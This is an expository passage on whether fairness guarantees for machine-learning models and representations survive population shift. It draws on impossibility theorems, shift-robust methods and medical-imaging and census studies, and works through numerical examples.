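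A small fairness gap doesn't show that removal succeeded either. After adversarial training on the edema task, Parikh and colleagues measured an equalized odds gap of only 3 points, yet a probe identified sex with an AUROC of 0.95. One explanation, from Cerrato and colleagues, is that a classifier that predicts poorly can look fair. When the label and the group are correlated, a model that has learned little about the label also separates the groups less.

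### When the encoded information is an unneeded shortcut

Ordinary training can encode far more about the group than the task requires. In the X-ray experiments with half of women's positives removed, the best probe for sex scored 0.98 after ordinary training. Class-conditional invariance reduced this to about 0.6, while AUROC for the diagnoses fell by less than 0.01. Most of the information about sex was therefore unnecessary for these diagnoses, contrary to the futility proposition's assumption that ordinary training ignores whatever doesn't help. Removing this information made the error rates more equal, reducing the equalized odds gaps from about 10 points to 2 or less, but it did not make the diagnoses more accurate.

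Such information is dangerous when a model uses it as a shortcut. In a known example, a model that detects chest tubes can identify many patients with a collapsed lung without using the appearance of the lung, but it may then miss untreated patients, who have no tube. The shortcut still predicts the label when the population stays the same, so removing it can lower average accuracy while helping the untreated patients it misses.

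Partial removal may be enough. At half strength, marginal alignment of the X-ray representations left equalized odds gaps of 2 points for edema and 1 for cardiomegaly. Near full strength, both gaps rose to 5 points, probably because ordinary training gave the lower-prevalence group scores that were too low for equal error rates and strong alignment raised them too much. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits in earlier studies came from incomplete removal. They recommend keeping only the group information needed for accurate and fair predictions.

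### Differences that class-conditional invariance hides

Class-conditional invariance treats everybody with the same label as interchangeable, although they may differ in ways that matter. Suppose 100 people in each group have a disease, and it is severe in 30 of those in group A and 60 in group B, perhaps because doctors diagnose group B later. If the label records only whether a person has the disease, the representation must have the same distribution among these patients in both groups, so it cannot place 30 people from A and 60 from B in a region for severe cases.

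An encoder might place 45 from each group there. At least 15 people in A with mild disease would then look severe, and at least 15 in B with severe disease would look mild. Two patients with the same symptoms could receive different representations because of their group, which is the kind of treatment fairness methods are supposed to prevent.

Parikh and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their experiments don't measure the harm, because the labels record only the presence of a condition. But they found that class-conditional invariance made scores less reliable as estimates of risk. On the edema task, it led the model to overestimate women's risk by 5 points on average and underestimate men's by 2, whereas ordinary training was off by about 1 point or less for each group.

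How much the hidden differences matter depends on how the representation is used. A hospital that uses it only to detect the disease may lose little. If the hospital passes it to a vendor that decides which patients to treat first, as the 2013 proposal would allow, people in group B with severe disease could wait longer. The hospital could instead require the representation to have the same distribution across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis and severity, but it would need reliable severity records to train the encoder.

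## Which fairness guarantees survive a change of population

In the firm's files, any classifier that a vendor builds on a representation recording only the professional certificate satisfies demographic parity. Suppose a second firm uses the same encoder, but there everyone in group A holds the certificate and nobody in group B does. A classifier that selects certificate holders satisfies parity at the first firm, but at the second it selects all of A and none of B.

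Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that every useful representation can stop being fair when the population changes. Guarantees are possible if the user knows that some aspect of the population will stay the same, or knows how much the population can change.

### No representation is fair for every population

The proof for demographic parity is short:

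1. Take any classifier that accepts some of the people it might meet and rejects others. It must accept some possible members of one group and reject some possible members of the other. (If it accepts all of A, for instance, it must reject somebody in B, or it would accept everyone.)
2. Choose a population in which one group contains only people the classifier accepts and the other only people it rejects.
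3. In that population, the demographic parity gap is 100 points.

If a representation gives any two people different values, a classifier that uses it can be unfair in some population. Only a representation that gives everybody the same value guarantees fairness in every population, but it is useless.

A similar argument works for equalized odds, unless the classifier is always right or always wrong. In the simplest case, group A contains only qualified people whom the classifier rejects, and group B contains only qualified people whom it accepts. The true positive rate is then 0% for group A and 100% for group B.

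Lechner and colleagues explain that in most, if not all, earlier papers reporting fair representations, the encoder's designer had data from the same population used to test fairness. They doubt that this is realistic, because applicants differ between universities, bank branches and years.

The theorem shows that a bad population exists, but not that a firm is likely to encounter one. Few employers will find that certificates divide their applicants perfectly by group.

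### Two tasks on the same people

The 2013 proposal also promised that vendors could use one representation for many tasks. If the population stays the same, marginal invariance keeps this promise for demographic parity, which ignores labels. For equalized odds, Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can do all of the following for two different tasks, unless each label is equally common in both groups:

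- allow perfect predictions for both tasks
- make every classifier satisfy equalized odds on one task
- make every classifier satisfy equalized odds on the other task

Suppose the firm wants to predict whether an employee will perform well and whether they will stay for two years. A representation that allows perfect predictions of both also lets a vendor use one label as a prediction of the other. The next table gives invented figures for 100 people in each group.

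| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good performers who stay | 40 | 24 |
| Good performers who leave | 10 | 6 |
| Others who stay | 20 | 28 |
| Others who leave | 30 | 42 |

If a vendor predicts that everyone who stays performs well, the prediction selects 80% of good performers and 40% of the others in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But predicting that every good performer stays violates equalized odds, because among people who stay, it selects 40 of 60 in group A (67%) and only 24 of 52 in group B (46%). According to the theorem, the two predictions can't both be fair whenever prevalence differs between the groups.

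The theorem has an exception that the paper omits. If the tasks are exact opposites, such as predicting who stays and predicting who leaves, a representation that stores only whether each person stays meets all three requirements.

The theorem also concerns perfect accuracy and exact fairness, so it doesn't rule out partial success. For example, Madras and colleagues' encoder narrowed but did not close the gaps on ten medical conditions they had not trained it for.

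### What the vendor wants

How much a representation must guarantee depends on who uses it. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three users:

- A *malicious* user wants to discriminate, so the representation must make every possible classifier fair.
- An *accuracy-driven* user wants the fewest errors and ignores fairness, so only the most accurate classifiers need to be fair.
- A *fairness-driven* user looks for a fair classifier with acceptable accuracy, so at least one such classifier must exist.

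The impossibility results above concern malicious users. A user who aims for accuracy is less of a threat to equalized odds. If the representation allows perfect predictions, the most accurate classifier makes no errors on either group in any population, so it satisfies equalized odds. In practice, labels are rarely so predictable, and a user with little data may not find the most accurate classifier.

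The kind of user also determines whether deleting a feature helps. An extra feature can only increase a malicious user's ability to discriminate and a fairness-driven user's ability to be fair. For an accuracy-driven user, the same feature can increase or reduce unfairness depending on which other features are present, even if it has no correlation with the group or the label.

A regulator can't approve features one at a time. Suppose members of group A work either day shifts in the north building or night shifts in the south building, and members of group B work the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the building nor the shift alone gives any information about the group, but together they identify it exactly.

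### When the mix of people changes

The simplest change to handle is one in the groups' sizes. Demographic parity and equalized odds compare rates within groups, so neither gap changes if each group still contains the same kinds of people. A model that selects 50% of A and 38% of B has a gap of 12 points whether B is half of the applicants or a tenth. (One of Lechner and colleagues' illustrations, in which a bank branch has a different ratio of applicants from the training data, is therefore misleading. A change in that ratio alone can't break demographic parity.)

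Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, base their definition of fairness on how much a model's selection rate changes with the mix of groups. If a model selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, its overall selection rate falls from 50% to 38% as B's share grows from zero to the whole population. This 12-point drop is the largest possible change in the overall rate, and it equals the demographic parity gap. Limiting the gap therefore limits how much the overall rate can vary with the mix of groups, even when the new mix isn't known in advance.

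A change in the distribution of some other attribute, such as sex, can cause more trouble because it can widen the demographic parity gap. Suppose a model selects 60% of men in both groups, but 40% of women in group A and 20% of women in group B. If women make up the same share of each group, the gap is 20 percentage points multiplied by that share. The gap is 2 points when women are 10% of each group and 10 points when they are 50%.

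Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, offer a method called Shifty for this situation. It assumes that only the proportions of one attribute change, here sex, and that people with the same value of that attribute are otherwise distributed as before. The user supplies a fairness limit, a confidence level and the attribute's new proportions. Shifty then works as follows:

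1. It divides the data and trains a candidate model on one part.
2. It reweights the other part to match the new proportions, as in importance weighting.
3. It computes an upper confidence bound on the model's unfairness in the reweighted data.
4. It returns the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

If the user knows only a range for the new proportions, Shifty uses the worst case within that range. With a limit of 5 points, the model above could pass if women will make up 10% to 20% of applicants, because the gap would then be at most 4 points, but it could not pass if they might make up half. A wide range or a small sample makes it more likely that Shifty will find no solution. The version the researchers tested also relies on a statistical approximation that can fail on very small datasets.

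Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult data, measuring fairness by race while the proportions of men and women changed, and on records of 43,303 Brazilian university students, measuring fairness by sex while the racial mix changed. They report that models from older methods sometimes broke the fairness limit after the shift, while Shifty's did not. With enough data, Shifty also lost no accuracy. But the researchers created the new populations by resampling, which made their assumption about the shift true. The tests therefore show that the method works under that assumption, but they don't measure how often real changes satisfy it.

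### When only prevalence changes

Now suppose the share of good performers within group B falls from 30% to 10%, but the good performers still look like B's earlier good performers, and the other employees in B still look like the earlier others. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that equalized odds carries over exactly in this case.

The reason is that a classifier's true positive rate depends only on what positives look like, and its false positive rate only on what negatives look like. If neither changes, both rates stay the same. But the selection rate mixes the two:

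$$\text{selection rate} = \pi\,t + (1-\pi)\,f$$

Here $\pi$ is the group's prevalence, $t$ its true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate. For the model with rates of 80% and 20%, the results are:

| Group and prevalence | Selection rate | Share of "good" predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 50% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 | 80% |
| Group B, 30% | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 | 63% |
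| Group B, 10% | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 | 31% |

When the population changes, the demographic parity gap doubles to 24 points although the error rates stay the same. The share of "good" predictions that are correct also falls by half in group B, so a manager who trusts such a prediction about someone in B will usually be wrong.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a classifier that satisfies demographic parity at one pair of prevalences will generally fail at another. One exception is a classifier whose predictions carry no information about the label. The other is a change that happens to balance between the groups:

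$$\frac{\text{change in }\pi_A}{\text{change in }\pi_B}=\frac{t_B-f_B}{t_A-f_A}$$

If the classifier has the same error rates in both groups, the prevalences must rise or fall by the same number of points.

The same reasoning applies to representations. Parikh and colleagues show that class-conditional invariance survives a change in prevalence, but marginal invariance does not. A group's representations are a mixture of those of its positive and negative members, and a change in prevalence changes their proportions.

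The experiment trained encoders on data with equal prevalence in both groups, then tested them on data with increasingly wide prevalence gaps. The table compares results at equal prevalence and at the largest gap, each averaged over three random starts.

| Type of invariance | Measure | Equal prevalence | Largest prevalence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Demographic parity gap | 2 points | 19 points |
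| Class-conditional | Equalized odds gap | 5 points | 3 points |
| Class-conditional | Demographic parity gap | 1 point | 32 points |

Demographic parity deteriorated more under class-conditional invariance. The selection-rate formula implies this if that model separated positives from negatives better, because a larger difference between $t$ and $f$ makes the selection rate more sensitive to prevalence.

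### Restoring demographic parity

A firm that must satisfy demographic parity can adjust its cutoffs for the new population, even before it has any labels there. If the model selects 26% of group B at the second firm, and its rates are still 80% and 20%, the prevalence must be

$$\pi=\frac{0.26-0.20}{0.80-0.20}=10\%$$

Asiaee and Aryan's method estimates each group's prevalence from unlabelled records, corrects the scores accordingly and chooses a separate cutoff for each group. In the firm's files, for example, a certificate holder in group B has a 45% chance of a good rating. If prevalence in group B falls from 30% to 10%, the corrected chance is 17.5%.

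On Adult data resampled to give the two groups prevalences of 15% and 40%, the method cut the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. On artificial data, it cut the gap from 10.6 points to 2.0, but choosing new cutoffs without correcting the scores cut it almost as much, to 2.3. The new cutoffs gave the groups different error rates, which raised the equalized odds gap on the artificial data from about 3 points to 15.

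The adjustment also requires knowing each applicant's group. In the 2013 proposal the vendor never sees that information, so the regulator would have to set the cutoffs or recalculate the representation for each new population.

### Limits on how much fairness can worsen

Sometimes a firm knows only that prevalence won't change by more than a certain amount. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, turn such a limit into a limit on unfairness. For two groups, if only prevalence changes, they prove that

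$$\text{new parity gap}\;\le\;\text{old parity gap}+b_A\,|t_A-f_A|+b_B\,|t_B-f_B|$$

where $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the largest possible changes in the groups' prevalences. In the running example, prevalence stays the same in A and changes by 20 points in B. The limit is $0.12 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, which is exactly the gap that occurs.

The bound can also be much larger than the actual gap, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the changes. If prevalence falls by 20 points in both groups, the selection rates become 38% and 26% and the gap stays at 12 points, but the bound is 36 points.

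For a useful classifier, $t$ is much larger than $f$, so the bound is looser for more accurate classifiers. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee that fairness will transfer. The trade-off applies to demographic parity but not to equalized odds, which doesn't change in this setting.

A second bound covers covariate shift, where the inputs change but their link to the labels does not. For each group it adds

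$$\sqrt{s\,(1-s)\,V}$$

to the old parity gap. Here $s$ is the group's old selection rate, and $V$ is the variance of the ratio between how common each kind of person is in the new population and in the old one. Suppose the firm selects certificate holders and their share of group B falls from 50% to 30%. The ratio is 0.6 for people with a certificate and 1.4 for people without, so $V$ is 0.16 and the bound adds 20 points. Again this is exactly what happens, since the selection rate in B falls from 50% to 30%.

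Chen and colleagues compared both bounds with real changes in about 1.6 million US census records, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For models trained on a state's 2014 data and tested on its 2018 data, the bound for prevalence overestimated the change in the parity gap between women and men, but by less than about a factor of ten. For models moved from one state to another, the bound for inputs was useful only at some cutoffs.

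The two bounds cannot simply be added when prevalence and inputs both change. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) takes a more general approach and certifies the worst unfairness over all populations within a chosen statistical distance of the original.

### Why the reason for a change matters

These guarantees depend on why prevalence changed, not just on how much. In World 2, certificate holders have a 75% chance of performing well and other people 25%. Suppose the share of good performers in group B falls to 30% at the second firm. This could happen because good performers became rarer but are as likely as before to hold a certificate, or because fewer people in B hold one. The table shows what happens in each case if the firm selects certificate holders.

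| Group B | Original firm | Good performers become rarer | Certificates become rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who perform well | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Share who hold a certificate | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Certificate holders who perform well | 75% | 56% | 75% |

If good performers become rarer, equalized odds still holds, but certificate holders in the two groups are no longer equally likely to perform well. If certificates become rarer, certificate holders remain equally likely to perform well, but the groups' true positive rates come to differ by 50 percentage points. Choosing a guarantee that will last requires knowing which kind of change to expect.

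Both kinds of change seem to occur in the census data. Chen and colleagues found that inputs such as race and weekly working hours differed much more between states than the income label did. Within a state, the label changed more over time than the inputs did.

Equalized odds can also fail when prevalence stays the same. Suppose a model detects 90% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones. At one hospital, two thirds of the cases in each group are severe, so the true positive rate is 80% for both. At another, only one third of group B's cases are severe, perhaps because doctors there diagnose B earlier, so B's true positive rate falls to 70%.

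A change in label bias can have a similar effect on the measurements. In the earlier World 2 example, a model with equal true error rates had false positive rates of 37% in group B and 20% in group A when measured against the biased ratings. At a firm with accurate ratings, the same model would show no gap, although its treatment of good performers and of other employees would not have changed.

### Models fitted to a selected sample

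Training data can also differ from the population because somebody decided who would enter them, as with a lender that records repayment only for people it accepts. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, ask when a model fitted to such a sample remains valid for everyone. (A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group.) Their condition is that, among people with the same inputs to the model, selection must not depend on the label. Then

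$$P(y \mid z,\ \text{selected}) = P(y \mid z)$$

where $z$ stands for everything the model uses.

Suppose 200 people apply to the firm and half of them hold a certificate. The firm hires all 100 certificate holders, of whom 75 perform well, and 20 of the others at random, of whom 5 perform well. The success rates in the firm's files, 75% and 25%, are correct for the two groups, so a model fitted to the files is valid for all 200 applicants.

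Other figures from the same files do not hold for all applicants. Among the people hired, 67% perform well, compared with 50% of all applicants. Selecting certificate holders gives a true positive rate of 94% among the people hired but 75% among all applicants. A valid model can therefore have misleading fairness measurements.

The model becomes invalid if interviewers use information that the files don't contain. If they chose the 20 people without certificates after watching them do a trial task, 15 of the 20 might perform well. The model would then estimate a 75% chance of success for everyone without a certificate, when the true chance is 25%.

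Pfohl and colleagues work out the effects of different kinds of selection. The table applies to the model that predicts most accurately on the selected data using both the features and the group.

| Selection depends on | The model's scores in the full population |
|---|---|
| Features, group or both | Correct in every group |
| Label only | Wrong, but a given score means the same actual risk in every group |
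| Label together with features or group | No guarantee |

When selection depends on features or group, a model that doesn't use the group can give correct scores in every group only if the group also doesn't help to predict the label once the features are known.

The researchers simulated three kinds of selection, training models on 50,000 selected records and testing them on 20,000 unselected ones, and the results matched the theory. In one case, they kept 80% of positives and 40% of negatives, which turns a true risk of 30% into a score of 46% in both groups. In another, they kept 80% of negatives in both groups, but 50% of positives in the first group and 25% in the second. A person with a true risk of 50% would then score 38% in the first group and 24% in the second.

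Blum and Stangl's equal opportunity rule can correct for some selection bias that depends on both label and group. However, it assumes that positive labels are equally common across groups in the full population, and the selected sample alone is not enough to confirm this.

Even when the model is valid, its scores may not satisfy equalized odds. In Pfohl and colleagues' analysis, equalized odds follows only when people with the same label have the same distribution of features in every group and the model doesn't use group membership. Otherwise, the most accurate model can have unequal error rates no matter how representative its data are.

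### What the user must know about the new population

| Guarantee | What must stay the same | What else the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| The demographic parity gap is unchanged when group sizes change | The inputs within each group | Nothing |
| A fairness limit holds with a chosen confidence (Giguere and colleagues) | Everything else about people with the same value of the changing attribute | The attribute's new proportions, or a range for them |
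| The equalized odds gap is unchanged when prevalence changes | The inputs among people with the same group and label | Nothing |
| The demographic parity gap stays below a limit when prevalence changes (Chen and colleagues) | The inputs among people with the same group and label | The largest possible change in each group's prevalence |
| New cutoffs restore demographic parity (Asiaee and Aryan) | The inputs among people with the same group and label | Each person's inputs and group, but no labels |
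| The demographic parity gap stays below a limit when inputs change (Chen and colleagues) | The link from inputs to labels | How far the inputs can change in each group |
| A model fitted to a selected sample gives correct scores (Pfohl and colleagues) | The link from the model's inputs to the label | That selection did not depend on the label among people with the same inputs |

The firm can check whether inputs have changed within each group by comparing unlabelled records from the two firms. Conditions that involve labels are harder to check. A selection rate of 26% in group B could mean that prevalence has fallen to 10% and equalized odds still holds. It could also mean that prevalence is still 30% and the true positive rate has fallen to 40%, since $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.2$ is also 0.26. In that case the model would miss 60% of the good performers in B and only 20% of those in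 A.

The second firm would need some reliable ratings of its own to tell these cases apart. With a sample of 100 good performers from each group, it could estimate the difference in true positive rates with a standard error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 80% to 40%, but not a fall to 75%. The firm could also use the sample to measure equal opportunity directly, without assuming anything about how the population had changed.

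## Fairness measured in new hospitals, places and years

When a diagnostic model moves to a new hospital, the patients, scanners, labels and disease prevalence may all change at once. Every guarantee in the previous section requires something to stay the same, so in practice a hospital has to measure fairness again. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale. It found that a model's accuracy where it was trained predicted its accuracy elsewhere, but its fairness often did not carry over.

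### Models from one hospital on five other collections

The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. Each model detected either fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or "no finding", meaning an image without signs of disease. They combined these four tasks with four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. One method was ordinary training, two reweighted the groups, and one averaged the model's parameters during training. The other two used an adversary to remove group information, one from the whole representation and the other separately among patients with the same label.

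They then tested the models on X-rays from Stanford, Alicante, Hanoi and two collections from Bethesda. Only the Stanford collection recorded race.

The fairness measure was the difference between groups in how often a model overlooked disease. For the three conditions, this was the difference in false negative rates. For "no finding", it was the difference in false positive rates, because a positive prediction means that the patient looks healthy.

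On the Boston data, ordinary models had error gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40 was about 20 points, and several methods closed it with almost no loss of AUROC. On the "no finding" task, however, models with smaller error gaps tended to have larger calibration differences between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

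The models that ranked patients best in Boston also ranked them best elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in another three. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with fairness measured by age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For detecting a collapsed lung, with fairness measured by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so a developer who chose the fairest model in Boston would tend to get one of the less fair models elsewhere.

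An invented example shows how a negative correlation can arise. At the home hospital, people in group B get X-rays earlier in the disease, when it is harder to see. An ordinary model misses 20% of cases in group A and 30% in group B. A second model recognises members of B from their images and raises their scores until it misses 20% in both groups. At another hospital, disease is equally advanced in both groups.

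| Share of cases missed | Home, group A | Home, group B | Elsewhere, group A | Elsewhere, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected model | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The corrected model has no gap in the setting where it was trained and a 10-point gap elsewhere, while the ordinary model has a 10-point gap where it was trained and none elsewhere.

### Which group's errors changed

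Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into parts:

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + (\text{change in B's error rate} - \text{change in A's error rate})$$

They illustrate this with an ordinary "no finding" model that they trained on the Stanford images and tested on the Boston ones. At Stanford, the false positive rate for women was 0.1 points lower than for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Boston it was 3.2 points higher. The rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the model now told more sick people of both sexes that they looked healthy, but the increase was much larger for women. (The published parts add up to 3.0 points, slightly less than the reported gap.)

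The equation holds for any model by arithmetic. It shows which group lost most from the move, but not why. It also shows that care can get worse while the gap stays the same. If both rates had risen by 3.9 points, the gap would have stayed at −0.1. Across the tasks and attributes the researchers examined, unequal changes of this kind made up a significant part of the gap at the new site.

A change in prevalence alone could not have produced these results, because it does not change error rates within each group. Prevalence did not fully explain the gaps in Boston either. When the researchers rebalanced the test set so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

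Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests at a second site for clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment.

### Choosing a model that hides the group

A developer must usually choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model from the Boston data alone. They first discarded models whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. One rule was then to pick the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Two others were to pick the model whose representation revealed least about the group.

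They applied the rules in 42 combinations of outside dataset, attribute and task, and compared each choice with the fairest model that a developer with access to the outside data could have picked. On average, the two rules based on hiding the group came closer to that model than the rule based on the smallest gap. The researchers also compared the fairest Boston model from each training method. The adversarial method that removes group information from the whole representation had the smallest average gap on the outside datasets.

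The invented example suggests a reason. A model must recognise the group to correct its scores by group, and that correction depends on a difference between the groups that may not exist elsewhere.

The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. One p-value is about 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on 42 settings could not produce even if one method did better in every setting. The researchers seem to have run the test on a large number of resampled averages, so the p-value depends partly on how many they drew. The 42 settings also share datasets and models, so they are not independent.

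The researchers measured group information with logistic regression, a linear model. Earlier tests showed that nonlinear models can often recover the group from a representation when linear models can't. The models that seemed to contain the least information about the group may therefore still have contained a lot.

### Adding bias to the training data

Comparing finished models doesn't show what kind of bias removal can correct. The experiments in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* address this by adding a known bias to the training data, using the 11 combinations of medical dataset and attribute described earlier. In each, the researchers left one group's images alone and altered the data of the other group, for instance women or people with darker skin, in one of three ways:

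- Presentation: they blurred the images of half of the group's patients with the disease.
- Prevalence: they removed half of the group's patients with the disease.
- Annotation: they relabelled half of the group's patients with the disease as healthy.

They trained an ordinary model, an adversarial encoder and a class-conditional one on the original data and each altered version, with five random starts each, for a total of 660 training runs. They tested every model on unaltered images.

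Removing group information raised accuracy for the altered group only when the bias was in presentation and subgroup separability was high. With the other two kinds of bias, it helped little or did harm, and where separability was low, it reduced accuracy for both groups. The class-conditional encoder showed the same pattern.

The paper doesn't explain why blurring was different, but a plausible reason is that blur revealed the group, since only one group had blurred images. An adversary would therefore push the encoder to ignore blur, which would make the encoder less likely to learn that a sharp image of a woman meant she was healthy.

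The result for annotation is more surprising because the annotation case resembles World 2, where dropping the group from the representation halved the true errors in group B. The firm in that example could drop the group without changing the certificate, but an adversary that removes sex from an X-ray may also remove signs of disease, which could cancel the benefit.

### How easily a model can tell the groups apart

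Subgroup separability matters because a model's prediction is a weighted average of what it would predict for each group:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g P(y \mid x, g)\,P(g \mid x)$$

Here $P(g \mid x)$ is the probability that a person with input $x$ belongs to group $g$. In the firm's files, 75% of certificate holders in group A and 45% in group B have good ratings. If the other details identify the group with certainty, an accurate model predicts 45% for a certificate holder in B. If they give no information about the group and the groups are equally large, it predicts 60% for everybody with a certificate. If they indicate an 80% chance that the person belongs to B, the prediction is $0.8 \times 45 + 0.2 \times 75 = 51\%$, just enough for selection. In World 2, where the low ratings are wrong, poor separability therefore protects people in B from the managers' bias.

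Medical images vary widely in this respect. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* reports how well models could predict the attribute in the same 11 combinations:

| Images | Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Sex | 0.64 |
| Retina | Age | 0.81 |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Age | 0.80 |
| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | Skin type | 0.89 |
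| Chest X-rays (two collections) | Age | 0.92–0.93 |
| Chest X-rays (two collections) | Race | 0.94–0.95 |
| Chest X-rays (two collections) | Sex | 0.98–0.99 |

The researchers relabelled 25% of one group's patients with disease as healthy, trained ten models on the altered data and ten on the original, and tested them all on correct labels. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. The models could learn what disease looked like from the other group, whose labels were correct. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as separability rose, while accuracy for the other group mostly did not fall.

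This agrees with what Ceccon and colleagues found in tabular data. But all six combinations above 0.9 use chest X-rays, and all five below it use skin or retina images from much smaller collections. The same is true of the experiments on removing group information. Some of the apparent effect of separability could come from the type of image or the amount of data.

### Why a fair test is hard to find

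A convincing test of removal needs biased training data and unbiased test data. Researchers rarely know every bias in a real dataset, and a hospital with enough unbiased data could train on that instead. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* acknowledges that deliberately added bias is only a substitute, because it is unlikely to be as complicated as real bias. Its tests also treat the unaltered images as unbiased, though they may not be.

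Testing on data from outside hospitals doesn't solve the problem, because those data can have biases of their own. In both the Boston and the Stanford collections, software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If radiologists at one site describe some groups' images less thoroughly, a model can appear less fair there even though it treats patients the same way as elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that measured gaps change between sites, but their results don't show how much of the change comes from the labels.

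### Whether partial removal explains both results

Yang and colleagues recommend removing demographic information so that fairness transfers. Parikh and colleagues argued in 2026 that invariance isn't desirable in itself, because it can hide real differences between patients and worsen predictions. The two groups differ partly in emphasis, since Yang and colleagues accept that a model should use an attribute that directly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

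The two results could also both be right if the amount of removal matters. Removing some group information might discourage a model from using it as a shortcut, while removing all of it might also destroy information about the disease. Several findings fit this explanation:

- Yang and colleagues compared only models that had kept most of their accuracy, and tested for group information with a linear model. Their comparison therefore probably included few models with complete removal.
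- In Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments, removal at half strength left smaller equalized odds gaps than removal near full strength, although they tested this only on patients like those in the training data.
- Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, weakened demographic information without an adversary or group labels. They trained models on images that they had rotated, sheared, shrunk and bent as if through a fisheye lens. The models encoded less about race, age and sex, and on chest X-rays the differences in error rates between groups shrank by 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex.

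These findings are inconclusive. Distorting images changes much of what a model learns, so demographic information may not explain Wang and colleagues' result. In the experiments with added bias, the researchers chose settings at which the adversary did no better than always guessing the larger group. Removal still helped with blurred X-rays, which counts against a simple version of the explanation. But a stronger probe might have found group information that the adversary missed, so even these encoders may have removed only part of it.

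A decisive experiment would vary the strength of removal in many small steps, from none to as much as possible, and test every model at several outside hospitals. It would need four further features:

1. Several strong nonlinear probes would measure the remaining group information, both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis.
2. Doctors who don't know the patient's group would check the diagnoses in the outside test sets.
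3. For each model with some removal, the researchers would train a comparison model that loses the same amount of accuracy for an unrelated reason, such as random noise in its representation. This would show whether the fairness gain comes from removing group information or simply from a weaker model.
4. The researchers would vary separability within one type of image, for instance by adding a mark that reveals the group more or less clearly.

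If the explanation is right, the gap at outside hospitals should narrow at first as more group information is removed, then stop narrowing or widen again as accuracy falls. If the gap keeps narrowing until all group information is removed, with no loss of accuracy in either group, Parikh and colleagues' objection would matter less in practice. If the comparison models are just as fair, removing group information did not cause the improvement.

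The number of hospitals would matter more than the number of models. Yang and colleagues had thousands of models but only five outside datasets, and only one for race.

### Census records and college students

Outside medicine, too, data can vary between places in different ways than it varies between years. In the census records that Chen and colleagues used, the inputs differed more between states, while the income label changed more over time. The label probably changed partly because wages rose while the $50,000 threshold between the two labels stayed fixed.

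When the researchers reused models from 2014 on 2018 data, accuracy could fall and the demographic parity gap between women and men could widen. A change in prevalence alone could widen that gap without making the models' errors more unequal.

The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change, and a study of students suggests that this matters more for fairness. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,307,789 first-year students who entered 23 US community colleges between 2010 and 2021. Their models predicted whether a student would return the next autumn. The researchers always tested on the 2021 class and extended the training data back one year at a time.

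Adding older data improved performance at some colleges and made little difference at others. At a third group, performance improved at first, then declined as the data went further back. A college that adds earlier years to include more students from a small group may therefore get more precise estimates of patterns that no longer hold.

To explain differences in fairness, the researchers measured covariate shift and concept shift for each of four groups, defined by gender and by whether a student belonged to an under-represented minority. Covariate shift is a change in students' recorded characteristics, and concept shift is a change in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. To estimate concept shift, the researchers used the outcomes of students with similar records to calculate each student's chance of returning, separately for the training years and for 2021. They then compared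 the results and subtracted the part of the difference that covariate shift could explain.

The fairness measure here was the largest difference in AUROC between any two groups. This difference was larger where the groups had experienced different amounts of concept shift (p = 0.002), but it showed no such association with unequal covariate shift (p = 0.92).

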